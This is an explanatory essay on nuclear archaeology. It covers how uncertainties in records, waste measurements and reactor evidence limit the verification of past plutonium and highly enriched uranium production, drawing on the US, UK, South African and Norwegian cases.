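# How the passage of time erodes the verifiability of past nuclear production

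## What it takes to check a declaration of past production

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) are the fissile materials that sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. Producing them is the hardest and most expensive part of building a bomb. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the world's stocks at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of that HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them.

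Many of these numbers are outsiders' estimates. Among the states with nuclear weapons, only the United States and the United Kingdom have published their military stocks along with some history of production, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024). A state that disarms, or accepts limits on its material, has to start with a baseline declaration, a first full statement of what it holds, against which inspectors measure later changes. Inspectors can check part of that statement by weighing and sampling what is in the vaults. To check the rest, which covers how much the state once made and what became of it, they depend on whatever evidence survives from production that may have taken place fifty or even eighty years ago.

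### Making plutonium and HEU

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it from uranium-238, which accounts for more than 99 percent of natural uranium. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays to neptunium-239 with a half-life of 24 minutes and then to plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days. In the neutron budget that *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993) gives for a production reactor, each fission releases about 2.4 neutrons, of which one sets off the next fission, about one makes plutonium, and 0.4 are lost. The yield is roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so a 100-megawatt reactor that runs 300 days a year makes about 30 kg a year. This plutonium is still inside the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically,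 leaving reprocessing waste.

Enrichment plants make highly enriched uranium (HEU) from natural uranium, which contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A plant separates natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a residue with less, called tails. Uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 counts as HEU. Weapon-grade uranium typically has about 93 percent, while most power reactors use uranium with 2 to 4 percent.

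Inspectors have difficulty telling whether a plant made weapon material or reactor fuel, because both leave much the same residue. By Fetter's figures, 1,000 kg of tails with 0.2 percent uranium-235 could come from making 5.5 kg of weapon-grade HEU or 220 kg of reactor fuel at 3 percent. Examining the plant doesn't resolve this either, because an operator can switch the equipment from making a large flow of low-enriched uranium to a small flow of HEU and back again, perhaps without anyone noticing.

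### Why a hidden remainder matters

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, counts material in significant quantities. The IAEA safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for HEU, 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 27 kg of uranium at 93 percent enrichment. Göttsche, however, puts the content of a moderately sophisticated device at as little as 3–4 kg of plutonium or 12–15 kg of HEU, so a count in significant quantities may well understate the number of weapons that a given mass could supply.

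Fetter asked whether a state might be tempted to keep enough plutonium for a dozen bombs "just in case", and whether fear of this might hold up disarmament. A dozen significant quantities of plutonium come to 96 kg. That amount hardly matters next to an arsenal of several thousand warheads, but it could decide who holds the advantage if every other state has cut its arsenal to twenty warheads or none. Even if no plutonium is hidden, a government that cannot rule it out has a reason to keep some weapons of its own.

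### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the listed material is what the state says it is, in the amounts stated, and complete if the state has left nothing off the list. An inspector can test correctness by going to the store, counting the containers and taking samples. These checks cannot test completeness, because any material the state has hidden is not in the store.

For its first two decades of comprehensive inspections, the IAEA in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's clandestine programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of that approach, and in 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to improve its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Verifying completeness matters most for states that may have produced nuclear material for decades before they owe the agency an initial declaration.

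Nobody can search a whole country for a few hundred kilograms of metal. Kretzschmar's *Digging in the past to pave the way for the future* describes the alternative of working out what should be there from the history of production and use, and comparing it with what the state has shown.

### The balance and its error

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

**expected stock = production − removals**

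Removals are everything that has left the stock through weapon tests, waste, transfers to other states, use as fuel or radioactive decay. Inspectors compare what should remain with the stock they measure, and the gap is called the inventory difference. In *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of its 1996 history of American plutonium, the US Department of Energy defines this as the difference between the quantity on the accounting books and the quantity found by a physical inventory.

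Neither production nor removals is ever known exactly, and the errors combine. Wood, Reid and colleagues (2014), in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology*, treat each quantity as a random variable. With removals lumped together, their formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) is:

**Var(expected stock) = Var(production) + Var(removals) − 2 Cov(production, removals)**

The covariance at the end measures how far the two errors move together. It is zero if they are independent.

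Suppose a state produced 5,000 kg of plutonium, known to within ±5 percent, and that 600 kg of it, known to within ±30 percent, has since gone into tests and waste. The state should now hold 4,400 kg. The error is 250 kg for production and 180 kg for removals, and if the two are independent, the combined error is √(250² + 180²), or about 308 kg. Even with production known to within 5 percent, the uncertainty in the stock amounts to 38 significant quantities.

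The errors in production and removals may not be independent. If the state recorded its waste losses as a fixed share of the material it reprocessed, overestimating production would also mean overestimating removals, and the two errors would partly cancel. The uncertainty would fall to 70 kg if the errors were perfectly correlated and rise to 430 kg if they always ran in opposite directions.

The ±308 kg reflects uncertainty and is not evidence of concealment, but a state could use that uncertainty to hide material. The IAEA glossary lists the usual ways to falsify the accounts as understating what came in or overstating what went out. If the invented state wanted to keep back 100 kg, it could claim 700 kg of removals instead of 600. The extra 100 kg is well within the ±180 kg uncertainty on removals. The false claim would lower the expected stock to 4,300 kg, which is the amount inspectors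 would find in the vaults, so the balance would close exactly despite the false declaration.

Wood and colleagues caution that an inventory difference means little unless the production estimate is accurate. South Africa built six uranium weapons and then gave them up. Its programme was small, but according to Göttsche, poor knowledge of how much uranium-235 remained in the enrichment tails left an uncertainty of 526 kg, at 95 percent confidence, in the uranium-235 content of the country's HEU. By South Africa's account, the actual gap between expected and measured stock was less than a fifth of that. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declaration was consistent with the plant's history, but it could not strictly rule out that the country had made more. Inspectors stated that all the HEU was accounted for only after they had fully measured the waste, which took several years.

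The error matters more as a state disarms, because it stays the same size while the stockpile shrinks. If the invented state destroys 4,000 kg under inspection, the expected remainder is 400 kg, still uncertain by ±308 kg. Wood and colleagues made a similar projection for Russian plutonium, assuming complete nuclear disarmament by 2050. With present estimates of production, the date when the stock reaches zero could fall anywhere in a window of more than ten years. Measurements at every Russian production reactor would narrow that window to about three years.

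### How large the doubts are in practice

The United States has one of the best-documented programmes. According to World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks*, nine reactors at Hanford in Washington State produced 67.4 tonnes of plutonium and five at Savannah River in South Carolina produced 36.1 tonnes. The country held 95.4 tonnes in 2009. The Department of Energy's inventory difference was 2.8 tonnes for 1944 to 1994 and fell to 2.4 tonnes in the later balance, to 2009, which is still 300 significant quantities. Göttsche points out that some or all of this plutonium may never have existed. The department traced 68 percent of the difference in its first account to the period before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and measuring instruments were cruder. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can repeat the measurements.

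American figures for plutonium removals have proved even less reliable. In 1996 the official figure for plutonium lost to waste was 3.4 tonnes. Robert Alvarez's *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, from the Institute for Policy Studies, used data on the waste itself to reach a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes. Of the 9.3-tonne increase, 3.7 tonnes had already been recorded under another category. The remaining 5.6 tonnes or so amount to about 700 significant quantities.

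Russia has published no official account of its production. Wood and colleagues cite independent estimates of 128 ± 8 tonnes for its weapon-grade plutonium and 737 ± 120 tonnes for its HEU. The plutonium error is 1,000 significant quantities, and the HEU error is larger than the combined HEU production of every state except Russia and the United States.

### Nuclear archaeology and the passage of time

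In a 1993 paper, Fetter proposed what he called "nuclear archaeology", the documentation of past nuclear weapons activities, especially the production and disposition of fissile material. The United States and Russia had just agreed to cut their arsenals from some 50,000 warheads to fewer than 10,000, and North Korea was making claims about its plutonium that Western analysts did not believe. Fetter proposed that inspectors start by checking the original operating records against each other. But people who know a plant well can invent a consistent false history, so he also identified reactor cores and enrichment tails as sources of physical evidence.

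Research has continued since then, mostly on plutonium, but use has lagged behind. Göttsche knows of no fissile material declaration that mentions these methods, and expects that fully developing and testing them will take at least another decade. The closest thing to a full application was in South Africa, where inspectors worked through daily operating records, interviewed former staff and ran forensic tests on the documents. Kretzschmar notes that nobody called it nuclear archaeology at the time.

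The evidence consists of records and the testimony of the people who kept them; the reactors and enrichment plants; the waste, including tails; and the fissile material itself, whose decay products can reveal when it was last purified. These sources cover different parts of the balance. Reactor cores, for instance, provide evidence of production but not of removals, while old waste can provide evidence of both.

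Some of this evidence disappears over time as archives throw out ledgers and the operators who could explain an odd entry retire and die. States also tear down reactors and bury waste where no one can sample it. These losses result from decisions or neglect, and a state could in principle prevent much of the damage. According to Kretzschmar, many facilities and documents in today's nuclear-armed states are already gone or are being lost.

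Radioactive decay runs at a fixed rate, and it does not always destroy information. Short-lived isotopes in waste decay within years or decades, but calcium-41, which neutrons create in reactor graphite, has a half-life of about 100,000 years. In stored uranium, decay products slowly build up, which can make the material easier to date as it ages.

Lost evidence widens the error in the balance. Suppose the invented state waits another generation before it declares. By then the reactor logs have been shredded and the reactors scrapped, and the best estimate of production is good to only ±10 percent. The expected stock is still 4,400 kg, but the error is now √(500² + 180²), or about 531 kg, which is 66 significant quantities instead of 38. A better survey of the waste would barely help. Even if it halved the error on removals, the total error would fall only to about 508 kg, because almost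 all of it now comes from the lost production history.

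## Operating records and the staff who can interpret them

An inspector would normally begin with the operating logs, which the invented state shredded. Operating records can cover a plant's whole life, and an inspector can read them without entering the vaults or drilling into a reactor. But even a complete set of records can mislead, either because the measurements were bad or because the reader doesn't know what the operators meant by their entries.

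### From logbook to production figure

A reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the energy it releases. Operators log the thermal power, and an analyst adds it up over time:

**energy = full power × capacity factor × days**

A reactor's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would have produced running continuously at full power. Suppose the invented state made its 5,000 kg of plutonium in a single 500-megawatt reactor with an average capacity factor of 80 percent. It would release 146,000 megawatt-days a year. At Fetter's yield of about a gram per megawatt-day, it would make 146 kg of plutonium a year and take a little over 34 years to reach 5,000 kg.

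The gram-per-megawatt-day rule gives only a first estimate. As fuel stays in the reactor longer, more of its plutonium fissions or absorbs neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, which make the remaining plutonium less suitable for weapons. An analyst therefore also needs the fuel records, which show when each piece of fuel entered the core, where it sat and when it came out. The analyst can use these to calculate the burnup, which is the energy drawn from a given mass of fuel. A reactor simulation can then convert the burnup into an amount of plutonium and its isotopic make-up.

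The used fuel then goes to a reprocessing plant. Batch records there should show how much fuel the operators dissolved, how much plutonium they recovered and how much they wrote off as waste. Shipping papers record the plutonium's transfer to the weapon factory. If the sender and the recipient both keep their papers, every shipment appears in both sets of records.

For an enrichment plant the calculation is a balance of uranium-235. Whatever goes in with the feed has to come out in the product or in the tails, so:

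**product = feed × (feed assay − tails assay) ÷ (product assay − tails assay)**

Assay here means the percentage of uranium-235. If a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.71 percent and recorded a tails assay of 0.30 percent, it should have made about 442 kg of HEU at 93 percent. If the tails assay was really 0.35 percent, the estimate falls to about 389 kg. An error of 0.05 of a percentage point in the recorded tails assay therefore changes the estimate by about two significant quantities.

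A short gap in the records can add less uncertainty than a badly calibrated power meter. If three years of the invented reactor's logs are missing, an analyst can assume that it ran in those years much as it did before and after, which gives an estimate of 438 kg. If the capacity factor could have been anywhere between 70 and 90 percent, that estimate is uncertain by ±55 kg. But if the power meter read 3 percent high for the reactor's whole life, the logs overstate production by about 150 kg, and reading more of them won't correct the error because every page contains it.

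### Fifty-two years of logbooks in Norway

Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, tested this kind of reconstruction on JEEP II, a two-megawatt civilian research reactor at Kjeller in Norway that ran from 1966 to December 2018. It was so small that even a production reactor of the same power, running continuously, would have needed about eleven years to make one significant quantity of plutonium. Its simplicity made it a good test case. The core held nineteen fuel assemblies, and neither the core nor the fuel design changed in 52 years. At a typical refuelling, the operators removed one assembly, moved a few others and added a fresh one.

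Scientists used the reactor's neutrons for experiments, for making isotopes and later for treating silicon. This work meant shutting the reactor down and starting it up again, typically several times a day, so an analyst could not estimate its output from its rated power and would need the logs.

No regulation set how long the institute had to keep these records, but most survived, including all of the operators' logbooks. When the team went through the archive in July 2021, it found that operators had kept the logbooks by hand throughout the reactor's life, with only minor changes of format. They had recorded every startup and shutdown and, at least once an hour, the main instrument readings.

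The paper charts fared worse. Up to eleven chart recorders ran at once, each drawing sensor readings in ink on a roll that moved 10 millimetres an hour. In a typical year they used about 700 metres of paper, so the charts from before 2000 alone would have stretched more than 20 kilometres. About 75 rolls remain, all from 2008 to 2013. Their shelves are labelled "KASTES ETTER 5 ÅR", Norwegian for "discard after 5 years". Reistad and colleagues suppose that staff considered the charts the least useful part of the archive, since the logbooks tracked the same data. They also noticed that the ink can fade significantly.

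From the early 2000s, digital recorders gradually replaced the charts. They stored a reading every 20 seconds on a memory card. Staff backed up the cards by hand, and all the files survive.

To see whether the records could reproduce the reactor's operation, the team picked an arbitrary week, from 31 January to 6 February 2010, when some instruments still recorded on paper and others in digital files. The digital files contained the current from ionisation chambers, which are radiation detectors around the reactor tank whose signal rises and falls with the fission rate. The paper rolls contained water temperatures. At full power and normal flow, the water leaves the core 6.15 °C warmer than it enters. The radiation detectors and thermometers work independently, so when both show a drop in power at the same moment, the drop almost certainly happened.

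On Saturday 6 February the reactor shut down six times. Its capacity factor was 67.1 percent that day and 66.9 percent for the whole week. The reactor released 9.36 megawatt-days over the seven days, equivalent to 4.68 days at full power. A production reactor would have made about 9 grams of plutonium while releasing the same energy.

One week out of roughly 2,700 is enough to demonstrate the method, but that week comes from the best-documented part of the reactor's life. For the decades before the digital recorders, the charts are gone and the handwritten logbooks appear to be the only hourly record left. An analyst could still use the logbooks to add up the energy produced in those years, but could not compare the operators' entries with a trace drawn by the instrument.

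The team also concentrated on power and left the fuel movements for later. It has built a computer model of the core that can simulate the reactor's history once someone extracts the data. All the fuel that JEEP II discharged is still on site, so the simulation could in principle be checked against it.

For *Reconstructing nuclear histories*, Kretzschmar and Göttsche (2023) gained access to the archives of a more complicated site, the former nuclear research programme in Karlsruhe, Germany. It had two heavy-water reactors, FR-II and MZFR, which ran between 1961 and 1984, and a pilot reprocessing plant. The programme was civilian, but other countries have used heavy-water reactors to make plutonium. Because Karlsruhe also had a reprocessing plant, researchers can use its archive to test the step of following fuel after it leaves the reactor, which they cannot do with JEEP II's archive.

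Kretzschmar and Göttsche use the archive to study how to work through a very large volume of paper, deal with gaps, and combine documents with physical measurements. Volume alone can be a serious obstacle. North Korea handed over 18,000 pages in 2008 to support its plutonium declaration, and according to Reistad and colleagues, little is publicly known about the outcome of the effort to check them.

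### Lost papers and poor measurements

The archives at Kjeller and Karlsruhe come from civilian research. For military production, the best public evidence is in the official accounts of Britain and the United States. Neither country could reconcile its accounts, though for largely different reasons.

Britain makes the fissile components of its warheads at Aldermaston in southern England. Most of the plutonium came from Sellafield, a reprocessing site in the north-west. For the UK Government's 2000 report *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, officials reviewed half a century of plutonium transfers into and out of the site. They found records of 16.83 tonnes coming in and 13.61 tonnes going out, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The actual stock was 3.51 tonnes, which is 0.29 tonnes (36 significant quantities) more than the records could explain.

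The officials attributed this mainly to the older records. The original documents for early transfers out of Sellafield had been destroyed, so the officials had to rely on the site's annual accounts. For other sites, the early papers were incomplete or missing. Where Aldermaston's own accounts had not survived, the officials reconstructed them from movement orders and other documents. The surviving records do not show who sent 0.37 tonnes of the plutonium that Aldermaston received. The officials had high confidence in the figures for the 1980s and 1990s, but less in those for earlier years, especially before the mid-1960s.

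A surplus can be a problem even though the plutonium is there. If Britain had declared only 3.22 tonnes and kept the rest somewhere else, its declaration would have matched the records exactly, and an inspector with only those records would have had no reason to object.

The review began at the point where plutonium left Sellafield. It did not trace the material back through the reprocessing plant to the reactors or try to establish how much plutonium Britain had produced. Nobody had ever brought the records of individual fuel discharges together, and the officials couldn't tell without an exhaustive search whether any were missing. Even with a complete set, they could not have matched the fuel entering the plant with the plutonium leaving it, because the available reprocessing records lacked the necessary detail. The plant had also handled fuel from civil power stations.

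The UK Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) reports that a considerable number of early records had been destroyed, as Göttsche recounts in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. Some of the surviving figures were rounded or had no unit of mass. An entry of "12" with no unit could mean 12 kg or 12 pounds (5.4 kg), and laboratory analysis cannot determine which.

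*The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the UK Ministry of Defence's summary accompanying the plutonium review, concluded that no state with such a programme could ever account for all its material with absolute accuracy. Early record-keeping fell short of modern standards, some records had since disappeared, and early instruments were less sensitive. The ministry nevertheless regarded the review as strong corroboration of its declared stock, since the discrepancy was only 1.7 percent of the plutonium that Aldermaston had received. That percentage is small, but it is less reassuring as a test of completeness, because the ministry already knew the size of the stock from modern accounting and used that figure to find the fault in the records.

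American records seem to have survived much better. The Department of Energy based its 1996 account on original papers going back to the early 1940s and electronic data collected since the late 1960s. Reistad and colleagues mention reports that the operating records of many, if not all, American plutonium production reactors still exist. The main weakness in the American account is that people could not measure some of the material properly in the first place.

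Waste from Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for weapons, is a good example. Between 1954 and 1970, the plant sent solid waste to Idaho for burial. Yearly figures for the plutonium in this waste survive, but the people who compiled them had only very limited means of measuring what was inside a container. In 1995 the two sites recalculated the amounts together, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) uses the new figures:

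| Year | Plutonium in waste, original figure (kg) | Revised figure (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4.5 | 54.1 |
| 1962 | 6.0 | 83.7 |
| 1966 | 31.9 | 153.2 |
| 1968 | 68.1 | 25.5 |
| 1954–1970, total | 332.5 | 1,101.2 |

The revised total for the years up to 1966 is more than seven times the original, but the original figures for 1967 and 1968 were too high. An analyst with a perfect set of the original yearly figures would have missed 769 kg of plutonium, or 96 significant quantities.

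The department believes that this waste explains most of the 0.9 tonnes still unaccounted for at Rocky Flats. Correcting the balance for it would reduce the national inventory difference from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6 tonnes. The difference had already fallen from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes because workers recovered plutonium while closing Rocky Flats and clearing out facilities at Hanford.

The US Department of Energy's estimate of the plutonium in American waste rose from 3.9 tonnes in 1994 to 9.7 tonnes in 2009. New waste accounts for 4.4 tonnes of the increase, most of it residue that the department had set aside for plutonium recovery and later decided to throw away. Only about 1.4 tonnes came from correcting earlier counts or including waste that they had left out. Alvarez's estimate for the Institute for Policy Studies, which covers the same years, is 12.7 tonnes, 3 tonnes higher than the department's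 2009 figure. The department warns that its waste figures have a wide margin of uncertainty.

Measurement error is smaller today, but it has not gone away. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2022/23* reports that the physical count of plutonium at Sellafield was 25.2 kg below the books that year. The 2024/25 edition reports a count 1.1 kg above them. The regulator's *Nuclear Materials Balance* attributes such gaps to errors inherent in every measurement system. Still, the 2022/23 shortfall was equal to about three significant quantities, at a site with modern instruments and regular inspection.

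Analysts can sometimes correct a poor measurement long afterwards. The Rocky Flats figures were up to forty years old when the two sites revised them. At Hanford, better modelling and newer data on the contents of the waste tanks added another 380 kg to the estimate for plutonium in waste. These corrections depended on the waste, or detailed information about it, still being available. No similar work can recover the Sellafield transfer documents, and if no copies turn up elsewhere, that part of the British uncertainty is permanent.

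Corrections may leave later readers with an old account that mixes figures of very different quality. *Plutonium*, the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 account, notes that the information in the national tracking system had changed over the years as measurement improved and accounting requirements grew. Two numbers in neighbouring columns can look equally precise even though one came from a modern instrument and the other from a rough estimate in the 1950s.

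### Knowing what an entry means

In June 1998, a working group at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, reported that it could not account for 170 kg of HEU from the 1960s. Some people suspected the uranium had gone to Aldermaston for weapons. The head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site and had set up the working group, insisted that the material had never existed. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, later recounted that Prime Minister Tony Blair accepted this explanation and was accused during the dispute of misleading Parliament.

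The official Safeguards Office reviewed the accounts and found no evidence of a loss. The figure in question was 170 kg of uranium-235, almost seven significant quantities. According to Hansard (1999), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the minister John Battle explained that the working group had misinterpreted thirty-year-old records because it misunderstood the accounting terms of the time. The group's own organisation had written those records, and they were still legible.

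The Dounreay group lacked tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. Operators know which gauge always read high, what an abbreviation stood for, and why a reactor shut down every Friday. They have no reason to explain such things in a logbook that only their colleagues will read. At JEEP II, a staff member with long experience of running the reactor helped the researchers with the archive. The researchers write that without this help it would have been hard to understand the significance of certain entries or draw conclusions from them. JEEP II was a simple reactor with a stable routine, so the records of a large military plant that changed its fuel and mission several times would probably be much harder to interpret.

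Even common technical terms can have different definitions in different countries. In the British account, plutonium is weapons grade if it contains 8 percent plutonium-240 or less. In the American account, the limit is just under 7 percent, and the next category up is fuel grade. A batch with 7.5 percent would be weapons grade in Britain and fuel grade in the United States. British records may not use either term, since British staff also called their categories "A" and "O" grade.

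Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and inspectors in South Africa used them alongside the documents. Retired operators who did the same job for years can usually describe the routine, the instruments and the vocabulary. They are much less likely to remember how many kilograms left the building in a particular month forty years ago, and any figure they give may come from a later report or a colleague. Interviews are therefore more useful for interpreting surviving entries than for reconstructing missing ones.

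Former staff may feel loyal to the programme or remain under a duty of secrecy. Interviewing them separately and comparing their answers would help, but only if enough of them are still alive. Personnel records can show who wrote or looked after a set of documents, and therefore whom to look for.

In both the British and American accounts, the doubtful figures are concentrated in the period before about 1970. Inspectors most need witnesses from that period, but those witnesses are also the scarcest. Someone who started work at JEEP II at 25 when it opened in 1966 would be 85 in 2026, and someone who started at Hanford at the same age in 1944 would be 107. Reistad and colleagues call document-based work time-critical because experienced staff are retiring. They add that decommissioning crews may scrap the equipment that produced the data, after which no one could check how the instruments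 behaved.

### Forged, withheld and missing records

All of this assumes that the state is honest. A dishonest one could alter its logs to show less production. The JEEP II study suggests how much work it would take to create the consistent false history that Fetter feared. To hide a single day of operation, a forger would have to change the handwritten entries for each hour, the trace on the temperature chart and thousands of digital readings from the radiation detectors, and make them all agree. The fuel records would also have to match, since fuel that spends longer at power contains more plutonium.

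An operating history is harder to forge when more kinds of record survive. Where only the logbooks remain, as for most of JEEP II's life, a forger would have to rewrite only those. A computer simulation that lets an inspector test whether a history is physically possible would also let a forger produce a false one that passes the test.

Forensic document examiners could look for signs of rewriting. Their main task would be to establish whether a page dates from the day written on it. According to Reistad and colleagues, paper is difficult to date directly over periods of a few decades. Examiners can check whether a plant used the same paper stock for long periods, but a forger might have found unused sheets from the right years.

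Ink is more promising. Some dyes, pigments and solvents were sold only at certain times, so an ink first sold in 1985 would expose a logbook dated 1970 as a fake. Ink also changes chemically as it ages, but the rate depends heavily on storage conditions, so this method works best for comparing pages that were kept together. A page with much fresher ink than its neighbours would attract attention, but a whole set of logbooks rewritten at the same time might not.

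Examiners can also light a page with wavelengths from infrared to ultraviolet, which can reveal alterations or a second type of ink. Writing leaves faint impressions on the sheets underneath, which help to show the order in which someone filled the pages. Special equipment can detect these impressions up to seven layers down and in documents up to sixty years old. By that limit, logbooks from before the mid-1960s are already too old for this test.

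Digital files have no ink or impressions, so someone can change a number in one without leaving a visible trace. A paper logbook can last for decades on a shelf, but digital files can easily become corrupted without continuous monitoring and maintenance. The team recommends scanning paper records without damaging them, keeping the originals in a climate-controlled archive, and storing the digital copies in a repository that meets international standards for long-term preservation.

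To protect the file of ionisation chamber readings from that week in 2010, Reistad and colleagues published its cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a standard algorithm calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one reading would produce a different string, so anyone can later confirm that the file is the one the team saw in July 2021. The hash provides no evidence about the eleven years before that. If someone had altered the readings in 2015, the hash would match the altered version. A state can therefore gain the most from this method by publishing hashes early, which is also why they could be useful in a treaty.

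A government may also hold genuine records and refuse to show them. Britain had no use in weapons for the lower-grade plutonium that its military reactors had produced, but it kept inspectors away from the material until placing it under international safeguards. The UK Government openly explained that knowing the amount would have helped outsiders calculate how much weapons-grade plutonium the same reactors had made.

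Secrecy restricts access to the earliest records most. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that technical information from the first years of a weapon programme is especially valuable to a country trying to build a simple bomb, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges nuclear-weapon states to take this into account before releasing anything. Records that were open can also be closed again. In its *Review of nuclear archive records*, the ministry says it has withdrawn a number of historic files on the weapon programme from general access at the National Archives while it assesses them.

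Reistad and colleagues wonder in a footnote why a state that wanted to cheat would fabricate records when it could more easily claim that they were lost or destroyed. Tests can expose a forgery and give inspectors proof of deception, but a claim of loss is much harder to disprove. Such a claim is also plausible, since Britain has lost early records and a Norwegian institute with nothing to hide labelled its charts for disposal after five years.

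The missing years may not be typical. Suppose the invented state ran its reactor at full power for three years and then destroyed the logs for those years. An analyst who filled the gap with the usual 80 percent would estimate 438 kg of plutonium instead of the true 547 kg. The state could keep the difference of about 110 kg, nearly fourteen significant quantities, without forging any records.

Inspectors can ask for the rule under which the state destroyed the records and check whether it applied that rule to other plants and years. They can also look for copies, as the British officials did when they used Sellafield's annual accounts in place of the lost transfer papers. A stricter approach would be to assume full power for every year without logs, so that a state gains nothing by losing them. But this would be unfair to a state that had lost its records by accident. If its reactor had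 run at 80 percent, the inspectors' calculation would show 110 kg of plutonium that never existed, and the state would have no documents to prove them wrong.

Reistad and colleagues expect inspectors to give documents little weight if reasonable doubts about their authenticity remain, and to return to physical evidence, such as samples from the reactor's structure.

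## Reactors and enrichment plants as evidence, before and after dismantling

It is harder for a state to replace the inside of a reactor than to rewrite its logbook. Some parts of the core stay in place for the reactor's whole life, and neutrons steadily change the atoms in them. By measuring that change, an analyst can estimate how much plutonium the reactor made, even if most of the logs are gone. Enrichment plants also leave physical traces, but researchers have found these much harder to interpret.

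### How neutrons mark a reactor core

A graphite reactor is a large stack of graphite blocks with a thousand or more fuel channels. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes the uranium more likely to absorb them. The blocks stay in place while operators replace the fuel many times. Manufacturers make this graphite from petroleum coke and purify it extensively, but traces of calcium, titanium, nickel and other elements remain and absorb a small share of the neutrons over the years.

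When calcium-40 absorbs a neutron, it becomes calcium-41, which is almost absent from nature. As long as only a few of the atoms have changed, their share depends on the neutron fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through a unit area of the material:

**calcium-41 ÷ calcium-40 ≈ cross-section × fluence**

An analyst can calculate a reactor's neutron fluence, the total number of neutrons that passed through each square centimetre, by measuring how much of its calcium-40 has turned into calcium-41. The calculation uses the cross-section of calcium-40, a measure of how readily the nucleus absorbs a neutron, which is 0.41 × 10⁻²⁴ cm². Fetter puts the neutron flow in a typical graphite reactor at about 10¹³ per cm² per second. If such a reactor runs half the time for 40 years, the fluence comes to about 6.3 × 10²¹ per cm², and about 0.26 percent of the calcium-40 turns into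 calcium-41.

A sample gives the fluence only at the spot it came from, and the neutron flow varies across the core, so analysts take samples from many places and fit a computer model of the reactor to them. For each part of the core, the model calculates how much plutonium the uranium in the nearby channels would have produced at the fluence there. The sum of these amounts is the reactor's lifetime production.

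Fetter set five conditions for a nuclide suitable for this purpose. Its half-life should be at least 100 years, so that little of it decays before anyone takes a sample. It should not exist in nature in significant amounts. It should not be a noble gas, because gases often escape from reactor materials. It should not be a fission product, a heavy element such as plutonium, or anything these decay into, because they may have contaminated the core. Slow neutrons must be able to produce it from a naturally occurring isotope.

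Of the 67 artificial nuclides that live long enough, only ten meet all the conditions. The parent element also has to be present in a permanent part of the core. Carbon-14 is hard to use in graphite because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from carbon-13. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 in the graphite, and the nitrogen content changes while the reactor runs. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite, and nickel-59 and nickel-63 for steel.

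He also considered lowering a radiation detector into the fuel channels to avoid cutting samples from the core. Only one of the ten nuclides, bismuth-210m, emits strong enough gamma rays for this, and the Hanford graphite contained too little bismuth to make a measurable amount. Inspectors therefore need physical samples of the core.

Laboratories can measure the nuclides to within a few percent, but Fetter expected the final plutonium estimate to be accurate only to about 10 percent, because the reactor's design, its operating record and the computer model are all uncertain. For the hypothetical state's 5,000 kg, that would be ±500 kg, no more precise than the estimate the state had left after shredding its logs.

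### Testing the method on graphite

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Hanford, turned the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) describes how technicians reduce a piece of graphite to ash, dissolve the ash, separate out one element and compare its isotopes in a mass spectrometer. The measurement requires as little as 100 billionths of a gram of the element and is good to 1 percent or better.

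Neutrons change the ratio between an element's isotopes by the same proportion however much of the element the graphite contains, so the analyst doesn't need to know the original amount. This matters because the calcium content of different grades of Hanford graphite ranged from 0.13 to 210 parts per million.

After trials on stored graphite from Hanford and from a French reactor, the laboratory ran a full test between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a civil power station in Wales. The team took 90 samples from one reactor. The operator supplied the design and operating history but withheld the plutonium figures to keep the test blind. The team estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a calculated standard error of 5.2 percent, or about 190 kg. The operator's figure was within 0.3 percent, or about 11 kg, of that estimate.

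The result shows that the method works on a real reactor, but one test cannot establish an accuracy of 0.3 percent. The expected error is 5.2 percent, so such close agreement was probably partly luck. The graphite also contained so little titanium, the main indicator, that the team needed special statistical corrections.

Trawsfynydd's operator was also unusually helpful. Wood and colleagues calculated that with about 30 well-placed samples from a production reactor, the error in the plutonium estimate would be about 7 percent with very little operating information and 2.55 percent with good information. Graphite temperature, for example, affects how neutrons behave, and an error of 100 °C in it changes the estimate by up to 2.6 percent. Core samples are therefore less informative when the operating records are lost.

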